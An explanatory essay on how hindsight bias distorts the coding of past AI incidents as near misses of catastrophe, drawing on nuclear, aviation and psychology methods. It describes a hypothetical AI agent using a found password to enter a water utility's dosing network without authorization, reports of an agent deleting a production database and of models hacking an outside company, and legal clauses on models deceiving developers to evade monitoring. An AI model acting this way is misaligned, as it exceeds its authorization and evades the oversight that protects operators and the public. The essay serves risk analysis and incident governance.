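# Hindsight bias when coding past AI incidents as near misses

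## What it means to code an AI incident as a near miss

Public databases of AI failures describe very different events, from a chatbot's invented legal citation to a robot's violent movements toward an engineer. Coding makes these events comparable by assigning each one to fixed categories, such as "severe" or "financial harm". The coder, who may be a person or a language model, does this by reading reports on the event. One category is the near miss, an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. Coders often assign this category long after the event, when they know the outcome and much else that nobody knew at the time. That exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable or more likely than it was because one knows that it happened. They may also make a related error, reading into an old event a danger that only later events revealed.

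In a hypothetical case set in October 2024, a water utility asks an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks through software tools) to compile a maintenance report. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it without authorization to log in to the network that controls chemical dosing. It reads settings for eleven minutes, until a scheduled password change ends the session. No setting has changed, the water is fine, and the utility files a one-page note.

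In October 2026 an analyst opens the note and has to fill in a column headed "near miss of catastrophe". The analyst knows that OpenAI's models have escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The utility's staff could not have known this in 2024. Whether it should affect the entry depends on what a "yes" in that column means, which the usual definitions don't specify.

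### Who codes incidents, and for whom

The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the most prominent collections, holds source documents called reports, such as news articles, court filings and company disclosures. For each event, an editor writes a short record based on the reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set the rules for these editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, and they stress that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on every factual claim. Other researchers then code the finished records for their own purposes. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, adapts a general framework for describing harm to the AIID's records and separates harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich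 countries, runs a separate monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, that uses news articles to track both incidents and hazards.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several sets of categories, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has yet applied any of the sets to the whole database.

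Many groups use these codes. The AI Incident Database lists system architects, product developers and policy researchers among its users. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds people who test safety measures and people who estimate risks for insurance policies. For regulators, the definition of an incident determines which events a company must report. Forecasters probably need near misses most, because they don't have a series of AI catastrophes to count and instead count events that look like the beginning of one. But data on near misses is limited. Mature high-risk industries routinely look for near misses to detect faults, while Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

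### Hazards, incidents and harm events

Wei and Heim order their terms by how close a risk has come to causing harm. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a flaw. A situation arises when that condition meets an outside environment. An incident is an event that either caused real-world harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss). At the water utility, the hazard is that the agent will use any password it finds. Putting that agent to work among files that contain passwords creates the situation, and the login is the event.

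A harm event is usually easy to identify because the person coding it doesn't need to imagine a different outcome. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

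The AIID calls a hazard an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the term in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because of a backlog of submissions that described risks without any event. One of their examples is a news story about researchers who fooled image classifiers by slightly changing street signs. That was not an incident, since no one had yet exploited the weakness. They compare the distinction to the one in computer security between vulnerabilities and exposures.

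Under this split, the near-miss judgment often decides whether an event that did no damage is included at all. The login at the water utility enters the incident collection only if a coder judges that it nearly did harm. Otherwise it is classed as an issue or dropped. The PocketOS deletion stays in the collection even if coders disagree about how bad it was.

### The near-harm test

The AIID uses the term "near harm" where most of the safety literature uses "near miss". Atherton and McGregor give editors a test for it. The AI system must have helped create "a chain of events that could readily have produced harm", and an external factor must have prevented the harm. This factor has to come from outside the system, so a safeguard that was built in and worked as intended generally doesn't count.

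If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually is not near harm. If a scammer uses a cloned voice and a bank employee steps in when the victim is about to transfer money, that is near harm if documents support both the chain of events and the intervention. A chatbot's wrong answer that no one relies on is usually an issue or a product error.

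The two robots may have made the same movement, at the same speed and the same distance from the same person, and differed only in what stopped them. Treating them differently is still reasonable. Without the safeguard rule, every automatic braking by a self-driving car would count as a near miss, and the database would fill up with cases in which the brakes simply worked. It is also fair to say that a machine that reliably catches its own faults did not come close to hurting anyone.

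Much depends on the word "reliably" there, though. Suppose the robot's self-shutdown works 95 times in 100. About five of every hundred dangerous movements then get past it, and whether somebody is hurt depends on who is standing nearby. A database that leaves out the other ninety-five has discarded the best available evidence of how often the robot endangers people. Aviation, which the AIID took as its model, defines incidents differently. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an aviation incident is a case in which the risk of an accident substantially increases. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, whether or not the extinguisher came with the aircraft.

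The boundary of "the system" is harder to settle. Atherton and McGregor allow an AI system to include human operators and organizational workflows as well as software. If the worker who cuts the power is the robot's assigned safety operator, the intervention looks very much like a built-in safeguard, and the textbook example no longer counts as a near miss. The voice-cloning example avoids this problem because the bank is clearly not part of the scammer's system. The same guide is less strict about attempted hacks. It allows a "failed step" to count as what prevented the harm, so an attack that fails through the attacker's own mistakes may qualify, but only if a real target was in credible danger, which is not true of every blocked probe.

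In the water utility case, the external-factor half of the test is easy to apply. The password change belonged to the utility's network, nobody designed it to stop an AI agent, and it happened when it did by chance. It is harder to judge whether the incident "could readily have produced harm", because the one-page note doesn't establish whether the agent would have altered a dosing setting if it had had another hour, or whether the equipment would have accepted the change. The analyst therefore has to construct an account of what would have happened next, and will base it on whatever an analyst in 2026 knows about AI agents.

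An analyst who confidently answers "yes" on near harm still doesn't know what to enter in the column. The harm in the robot example is an injury to one person, and Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not require catastrophic harm. Calling an event a near miss of catastrophe is a claim about its catastrophic potential, which is the chance that an event of this kind, in its actual circumstances, would have ended in catastrophe. The escalation probability is that chance written as a number, and the near-harm test does not provide the methods needed to estimate it.

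### Definitions that wait for harm

Many official definitions avoid these counterfactuals by excluding near misses. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly but sets higher thresholds, such as death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 of the Act requires reports within two days for that kind of disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, instead admits events that cause "or potentially" cause harm. The water utility's login could therefore enter the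 AIAAIC Repository, but it would not have to be reported under Article 73.

Requiring harm before an event counts as an incident is mostly the more objective choice, but coders can still stretch the criterion. In 2025 a Unitree H1 humanoid robot in China began to thrash about during a test, knocked over the computer that controlled it, and stopped only when people shut off the power completely. This is close to a real-life version of the AIID's robot example. The summary in the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) mentions serious safety risks but no injury. The monitor nevertheless labels the event an "incident" rather than a "hazard", on the ground that the robot endangered workers and so met the criterion of injury or harm to persons. This label counts danger as harm, so a count of harm events in that dataset includes some near misses.

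California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, mixes the two approaches. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three apply only when death, bodily injury or other harm has already happened. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

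That last condition requires a near-miss judgment, and it is hard to apply because the law's definitions give no baseline for "increased" and no threshold for "materially". The condition could mean that the deception itself made a catastrophe more likely, for example because the model ran unwatched for a week. It could also mean that the deception revealed that the model had been more dangerous all along than its developer believed, even if the deception didn't add to the risk. The New York State Senate text of an earlier bill was closer to the second reading, with the wording "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York has since replaced that wording with California's clause.

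SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from the control of a developer or user. A danger that no one could have foreseen is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the law, even if it was real. The definitions do not specify who must be able to foresee the risk, or as of what date.

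Hindsight hardly matters at first, because the developer judges soon after the event. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The duty takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). But New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that failed to report, for up to a million dollars on a first violation. Such a case would come months or years later, and the court would have to decide whether an old deception "demonstrated" increased risk at the time, while knowing everything learned since.

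The clause is also narrow. The water utility's agent deceived no one, and if it had disguised its logins, it would have deceived the utility, not the company that built the model. SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face hack, which was much more serious. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. On a plain reading, a model that breaks into a third party's servers without deceiving its developer or hurting anybody meets none of the four clauses. Most of what developers do report will stay out of public databases, because both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymized, aggregated information.

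### Dangerous, recognizable, recognized

When the analyst writes "yes" in the column, a later reader can take the entry to mean any of three things.

Coding an incident as a near miss may mean that the event was dangerous. In this case, the claim is that in October 2024 there was a substantial chance of a disaster, given that agent, that network and that dosing equipment, whether or not anyone knew it. Evidence that turns up afterwards also bears on this claim. If engineers take the same dosing controller apart in 2026 and find that it would have accepted any command from a logged-in user, the analyst should use the finding. But the analyst must not assess the danger as if a 2026 agent had logged in, even though a newer model might have gone on to change the settings.

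Or it may mean that the danger was recognizable, so that a specified observer could have identified it from information available on the judgment date, the date as of which the coder judges what people could have known. The coder can use a 2022 controller manual that warned of the missing check, but not the 2026 teardown, which came after that date. The choice of observer also matters, because a specialist in industrial control systems could have seen things in the note that a duty manager could not. How much the observer must have been able to see, and with what effort, is a separate question of standards.

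Coding an incident as a near miss may also mean that somebody recognized the danger on or before the judgment date. The evidence for this is historical, such as an email, a ticket or a remembered conversation. If an operator correctly wrote the next morning that the agent could have poisoned the town, then the danger was recognized, and was therefore recognizable, at least to a person with that operator's information. But a danger can be recognizable without being recognized, because people often overlook such dangers. A warning on file also does not prove that the event was dangerous, because people raise alarms about things that turn out to be harmless.

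Different users of a database need different claims from this list. An engineer deciding whether to replace the dosing controller and an insurer setting a premium both need to know whether the event was dangerous, but not whether anyone could have recognized the danger in 2024. A court deciding whether the utility was careless needs to know what was recognizable, and one that suspects a cover-up needs to know what the staff actually recognized. A forecaster may need to know both whether events were dangerous, to estimate how often such events escalate, and whether the danger was recognizable, to estimate how much warning people will get next time. If coders have applied "near miss" to events that looked dangerous only afterwards, the forecaster will overestimate that warning.

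Atherton and McGregor list hindsight bias among the errors that editors make, and describe it as treating a later recall, verdict or disclosure as though the risk had been obvious at the date of the incident. They advise editors to preserve the chronology and distinguish what was known at each stage. But the near-harm test in the same guide covers only the claim about danger, which is whether the chain could readily have produced harm. An editor can apply the test correctly to the water utility and enter "near harm", and a later reader still can't tell from that entry whether anyone in 2024 could have foreseen the danger.

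## Catastrophic potential and how it is estimated

The escalation probability of an event is the conditional probability P(catastrophe | event). Its value depends on how much of the event the analyst treats as given. If the analyst includes every detail of the water utility incident, the probability is zero, because the password changed after eleven minutes, the session ended, and the water stayed clean. To get a useful estimate, the analyst has to hold some facts fixed and let others vary.

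To estimate catastrophic potential, an analyst holds the actual circumstances fixed (the same agent, with the same access, on the same day in October 2024) and varies only matters of luck, such as the minute at which the password changed. An analyst could instead imagine the same agent in an account that can also silence the plant's alarms. The utility would want that estimate before handing out such an account, but it applies to an event that didn't happen. A third estimate, which puts a more capable 2026 agent into the 2024 session, is useful for deciding what to do about old password files today. All three estimates are legitimate, but problems arise when a reader mistakes one for another.

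The word "catastrophe" also needs a stated threshold. *Swedish national survey on MR safety compared with CT* graded accidents with medical scanners and included a single death in its "catastrophic" grade. The casualty threshold in California's SB 53 is more than 50 people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, has in mind something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The poisoning of a town of 5,000 people would be a catastrophe by the Swedish and Californian thresholds but would fall far short of Chin's.

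### Worst credible and worst imaginable outcomes

Suppose an airliner lands with weak brakes after a maintenance error and blows a few tires. The most credible accident would have been a runway overrun with some injuries and perhaps a few deaths. The worst imaginable accident is an overrun that kills everyone on board. An analyst who rates events by the worst imaginable outcome will give almost every flight the top grade, so the grades will no longer separate more dangerous events from less dangerous ones.

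Aviation analysts therefore restrict themselves to outcomes that the circumstances support. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, describes one such method in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). The analyst names the "most credible outcome" if the event had escalated into an accident, which ICAO calls subtly different from the worst outcome. The Swedish survey allowed more hypothetical outcomes, because its raters scored the worst case of "a similar incident", which need not share the circumstances of the actual one.

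Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. One of their ten cases was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated the realized harm at severity 2–3 and the potential harm at 4–5 if somebody had exploited the flaw. Separate grades are clearly better than a single severity code, but the higher grade assumes exploitation and doesn't reflect how likely it was. Two events with the same potential severity could differ a thousandfold in how likely they were to escalate.

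The outcomes that analysts consider credible also change over time. Since the Hugging Face hack, an analyst who codes a 2024 testing failure may list "the model hacks an outside company" as a credible outcome, even if it wasn't credible for the 2024 model.

### The nuclear precursor program

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed method for estimating how likely an incident was to escalate. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The program estimates the risk of core damage, which happens when a reactor's fuel loses adequate cooling. Core damage does not always lead to a public catastrophe, because the containment building may hold in the radioactive material.

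NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how reviewers screen reports of events at nuclear plants. Plant operators file reports on certain events, and a contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, fully reviews about 100 to 200 of them a year. Reviewers look for events such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system, and they drop about 85 percent of the reports. An open-ended criterion also lets them keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage.

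If a report passes screening, an NRC analyst may be able to rule out a serious risk with a simple calculation. Otherwise the analyst uses the plant's own risk model, which lays out the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that lead from a disturbance to core damage, with a probability for each step. The analyst edits the model to match the event, giving a disturbance that happened a probability of 1 and marking equipment that failed as failed. Equipment that worked or wasn't needed keeps its usual chance of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability. The analyst first calculates it assuming the crew repairs nothing, then considers what the crew could have restored in time.

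In June 1985 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost its main feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. An operator's error then cut off the emergency feedwater, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The crew shut a backup valve, restored the emergency feedwater by hand and used an injection pump to bring the pressure down. An estimate of the event's catastrophic potential treats the loss of feedwater, the operator's error and the faulty relief valve as certain, but includes the chance that the backup valve, the manual recovery or the pump could have failed. The NRC's estimate is one in 100.

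The commission compares each result with fixed thresholds. An event at or above 10⁻⁶ is generally a precursor, although the threshold is higher for disturbances at some plants, which excludes routine shutdowns. An event at or above 10⁻³ is a "significant precursor" and is reported to Congress. The commission had a performance goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

Some events involve no disturbance, only equipment that would not have worked if needed. For these, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage rose while the fault lasted. The NRC's list of precursors for 2024 includes an emergency generator fault at the Susquehanna plant that lasted 96 days. Its rating corresponds to an increase in that probability of between one in a million and one in 100,000.

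Very few reactor events come close to a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC's program evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had an estimated probability of core damage above 10⁻⁶, and 26 were above 10⁻³. A coder who labeled all 63,005 as near misses of a meltdown would have been wrong more than 99 percent of the time by the NRC's 10⁻⁶ threshold.

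### The aviation schemes

Airlines can't run a full risk model for every unusual landing, so they use quicker methods such as ARMS Event Risk Classification. The analyst first names the most credible accident, then judges how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. A four-by-four grid converts the two answers into a value from 1 to 2,500. The value doesn't depend on the actual outcome or, as ICAO's training slides note, on the probability of the event itself. Like the escalation probability, it is therefore conditional on the event.

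The European Risk Classification Scheme builds on the same idea. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires a rating of "the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome". A letter gives the severity of the worst likely accident, and the top grade, X, means more than 100 possible deaths. A digit from 0 to 9 shows how far the occurrence was from that accident, where 0 means the accident happened.

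To get the digit, the analyst works through eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a fixed weight from 1 to 5. For example, aircraft and equipment design weighs 5 and late recovery weighs 1. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event, ignores those before it, and judges whether each later one remained or had failed. If the evidence is inconclusive, the analyst can enter "remaining assumed" or "failed assumed". The analyst then adds the weights of the stopping barrier and the remaining ones, and uses a table to convert the sum into the digit. A change of one in the digit changes the numerical value of the risk tenfold.

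Suppose a warning system stops a large airliner from entering a runway on which another is taking off. The warning system has a weight of 3. Two relevant barriers come after it, each with a weight of 1: late recovery by the crews, and "protections", a category that includes luck. If the analyst assumes that both remained, the sum is 5 and the score is X3, which is worth 1,000 points and colored yellow. If the analyst assumes that late recovery would have failed, the sum is 4 and the score is X2, which is worth 10,000 points and colored red. The estimated risk is therefore ten times higher because of one assumption about something that never happened.

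Luck is part of these ratings. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation from the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that a serious incident may leave only one barrier in place, and that this barrier is sometimes luck.

### The barrier calculation

Neither aviation scheme yields a probability, but the same reasoning does if every barrier has a failure probability. Suppose that in October 2024 an engineer lists what stood between the utility's login and a poisoned town. The agent might have left the settings alone, and the engineer puts the chance of a dangerous change at 0.1. The dosing equipment might have refused the change, with a 0.2 chance of accepting it. Alarms and staff might have caught the overdose before anyone drank it, with a 0.05 chance of missing it. If these barriers fail independently, the escalation probability is

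0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000.

In 2026 an analyst repeats the calculation and raises the equipment's figure to 0.8 because of later knowledge:

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.004.

The event now looks four times as dangerous, even though the analyst has not used its ending. Whether this is a mistake depends on the reason for the 0.8. If it comes from a 2026 teardown showing that the controller didn't check commands, so that only a mechanical limit on the pump might have worked, 0.004 is the better estimate of the danger. If the analyst wrote 0.8 because the agents of 2026 are good at getting around such controls, that figure is wrong for 2024.

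The table, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much the answer depends on what the analyst holds fixed.

| Case | Agent makes a dangerous change | Equipment accepts it | Alarms and staff miss it | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual agent and access, 2024 estimates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Actual agent and access, after the teardown | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
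| Same agent, with an account that can silence alarms | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A 2026 agent in the 2024 session, after the teardown | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.012 |

Multiplying the figures like this is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the analyst needs the chance that the equipment fails given that the agent has made the change, and the chance that the alarms fail given both. Suppose the equipment's limits and the alarms run on one server, which is down 4 percent of the time and disables both when it is. That 4 percent is already included in the 0.2 and the 0.05, so neither figure changes. But the chance that both fail rises from 0.01 to about 0.042, and the escalation probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.004. Overlooking the server therefore distorts the answer about as much as the revision from 0.2 to 0.8. In the extreme case, where the alarms fail only when everything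 else does, the escalation probability is 0.05, fifty times the original.

Shared causes of failure are much easier to see after an accident than before it. The NRC lists them among the parts of its risk models that precursor analyses help improve. For AI agents, an obvious candidate is a language model used by both the agent and the system that monitors it.

### Where hindsight can still enter

These methods usefully exclude an event's outcome from its rating, but they include much other information learned later. The NRC deliberately counts anomalies discovered after the event. For example, if a generator fails its monthly test, analysts may determine that it could not have worked since its last successful test, and they then rate the whole month as if the generator was unavailable. This is right for a claim about danger, but the rating doesn't show that the operators ignored a warning,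 because they had no failed test to go on at the time.

The risk models change as well. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017, and added high winds in 2020. A faulty pump may therefore score higher in a 2021 analysis than an identical pump did in 2016, even if the earthquake and wind hazards are the same. The program's first major report, published in 1982, was probably the most exposed to hindsight. It covered events from 1969 to 1979, and its analysts chose and rated them knowing what had happened at Three Mile Island.

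The best protection against hindsight bias in these schemes is that much of their structure exists before the event. A European analyst can't add a ninth barrier for an awkward case or change a weight. The NRC's analysts start from an existing plant model, though they may modify it to represent the event properly. ICAO argues that rating only past events greatly reduces subjectivity, because nobody has to estimate how likely the event was. This is true, but ICAO concedes that judging the remaining barriers is still partly subjective, and knowledge gained after the event can bias that judgment.

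The schemes mostly move hindsight from the overall verdict into the choice of barriers and probabilities. They still improve on a label like "severe", because someone who doubts the 0.004 can find the 0.8, ask when and why the analyst wrote it, and change it back to 0.2. For some events, the NRC also makes a quick estimate within several days to help decide how to inspect the plant. Comparing that estimate with the later analysis would show how much it changed because of new information and other differences between the two programs.

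### Whether raters agree

Evidence on the reliability of ratings of catastrophic potential is limited and not very encouraging. Karanikas and Kaspers, in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, worked with a large European airline and had ten accident investigators assess the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events. They found low to moderate agreement. In a separate exercise with 14 experienced pilots, only four were reliable enough to use as experts. These were professionals judging a familiar technology, so there is little reason to expect more reliable ratings from people who code AI incidents from news reports.

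In *Life-threatening danger assessments of penetrating injuries in Eastern Danish clinical forensic medicine*, two assessors reviewed 169 past cases and judged how close the injuries had come to killing the victim. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.87 on how dangerous the injury had been but only 0.43 on whether to make a danger assessment at all. If AI incident coding works the same way, coders will disagree mostly about which events count as near misses, and published figures on agreement about severity will not show that disagreement.

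Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, since those who have all heard of the same later accident can share the same error. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that using experts, pooling their opinions and following a formal procedure all raise confidence in a safety analysis, but they leave open under what conditions the judgments are valid.

### What AI lacks, and what it has

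ICAO says that ARMS was not designed for use outside aviation, and that users need a barrier model for their own field before they start. AI has no agreed barrier model and nothing like the NRC's plant models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard to fix because nuclear-style analysis assumes engineers can specify most ways of failing in advance. But general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

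Data on barriers is missing too. Nuclear plants test their emergency generators every month and so build up a record of how often they fail. No comparable record exists for an AI agent's refusals, its permission checks or the people who are supposed to watch it. The AI Incident Database's safeguard rule widens this gap by excluding most cases in which a safeguard worked.

Recent work offers partial substitutes. Chin maps the steps from a hazard to a catastrophe without assigning them probabilities, which at least gives coders a list of what would have had to happen next. Jackson and colleagues describe how Wisakanto and others adapted nuclear-style risk assessment to AI. In this method, assessors trace such pathways and record a band of risk levels along with their assumptions. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each step depends on earlier ones, can properly account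 for a shared server or language model, but experts find it difficult to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. Updating these networks as new incidents come in helps with forecasting, but an analyst who uses a network updated in 2026 to assess a 2024 event brings 2026 knowledge into the assessment.

For the water utility, a single figure such as 0.001 would be more precise than anyone can justify. It would be more honest to give a range, perhaps from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and to list each barrier with its estimated failure probability, the evidence for that estimate and the date of the evidence.

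## Hindsight bias

An analyst who codes the water utility's barriers in 2026 already knows that nobody was poisoned and that other AI agents later broke into an outside company. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how knowing what happened changes people's estimates of what was likely and what others could have foreseen. Most of their experiments tested knowledge of how an event itself ended, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of knowing about later, separate accidents.

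### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper that began this research. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders knew only war on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

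One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that reported one of the possible outcomes as true. The British had actually won, so three of those groups read a false ending. All the students estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage. Those who read no ending gave a British victory 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who read no ending.

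Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the multiple tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand.

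The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending gave this fact 4.28, and those who read that the British won gave it 5.78. Knowing the outcome could also make a detail in an incident report, such as the utility's old password file, seem more relevant.

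An outcome can be evidence of how likely it was, so none of this is clearly a mistake yet. To address that objection, Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which new students read an ending and then tried to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. A coder must do something similar when judging an incident as of an earlier date. The table gives the average probabilities for the Gurkha war, in percent. The last two columns come from Hebrew-speaking students, whose uninformed answers differed slightly.

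| Outcome | Read no ending | Read that this outcome happened | Read no ending (Hebrew speakers) | Read that it happened, tried to ignore it (Hebrew speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

Most of the students seem to have ignored the ending of the Gurkha war rather well, but students did much worse with the other three events. In one of the therapy cases, uninformed students gave one outcome a probability of 39.4 percent, and students who were trying to ignore a report of that outcome gave it 57.3 percent. Across all four events, the probability of the reported outcome rose in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, which is hardly less than without the instruction to ignore it.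 Fischhoff attributed the weak Gurkha result to sampling error. That is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people, but it makes the Gurkha scenario on its own poor evidence that people can't set an outcome aside.

Coders usually judge what somebody else could have seen, and Fischhoff tested this kind of judgment in a third experiment. In it, 94 students guessed how students at other universities had answered without knowing the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed higher probabilities for it in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average.

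### Attempts to repeat the result

Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with a mean d of 0.60 (d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, fixed their plan in advance, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. Pinto (2024) also failed to replicate the effect, but both Pinto and Seda and colleagues combined hindsight with depressive symptoms, so the two failures may not be independent.

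The question's wording may explain some of the disagreement. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it 58.85 percent on average. After the experimenters told them to take the view from before the event, their average fell to 49.22 percent. So people can adjust when they are clearly asked for the earlier view. A column headed "near miss of catastrophe" doesn't specify that view, and a coder who answers from the standpoint of 2026 may be answering the question as written.

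### Remembered forecasts

People also misremember their own predictions. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, and 15 of his trip to the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their answers, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

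When students recalled their forecasts for events they believed had happened, about three quarters mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 percent when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84 percent when they were three to six months apart. In a line fitted to the median answers, an original forecast of 0 percent corresponded to a remembered forecast of 54 percent. The opposite error, remembering too low a probability for events that hadn't happened, was much weaker. Only 57 percent of students showed it, which could be due to chance. Many students missed the second session, and the researchers reached some of them only by mail, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

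### Three components

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment, as with the Nixon forecasts. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it.

An analyst who first hears about the utility's login in 2026 made no forecast in 2024 to misremember, so memory distortion can't affect the entry, but inevitability and foreseeability can. An exaggerated sense of inevitability ("an agent like that was bound to do damage") leads the analyst to overstate how dangerous the event was, while an exaggerated sense of foreseeability leads them to overstate how recognizable the danger was. Roese and Vohs define foreseeability as a belief about oneself, whereas the analyst is judging other people. This difference may not matter much, because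 Fischhoff's students seem to have answered for others by imagining what they themselves would have thought.

Memory distortion can still enter the record through witnesses. If an operator tells the analyst in 2026, "I knew that night it could have poisoned people," the operator may sincerely remember an alarm that nobody felt at the time. This matters most for the claim that somebody recognized the danger. Given the Nixon study, an email from October 2024 is much stronger evidence for that claim than an interview two years later.

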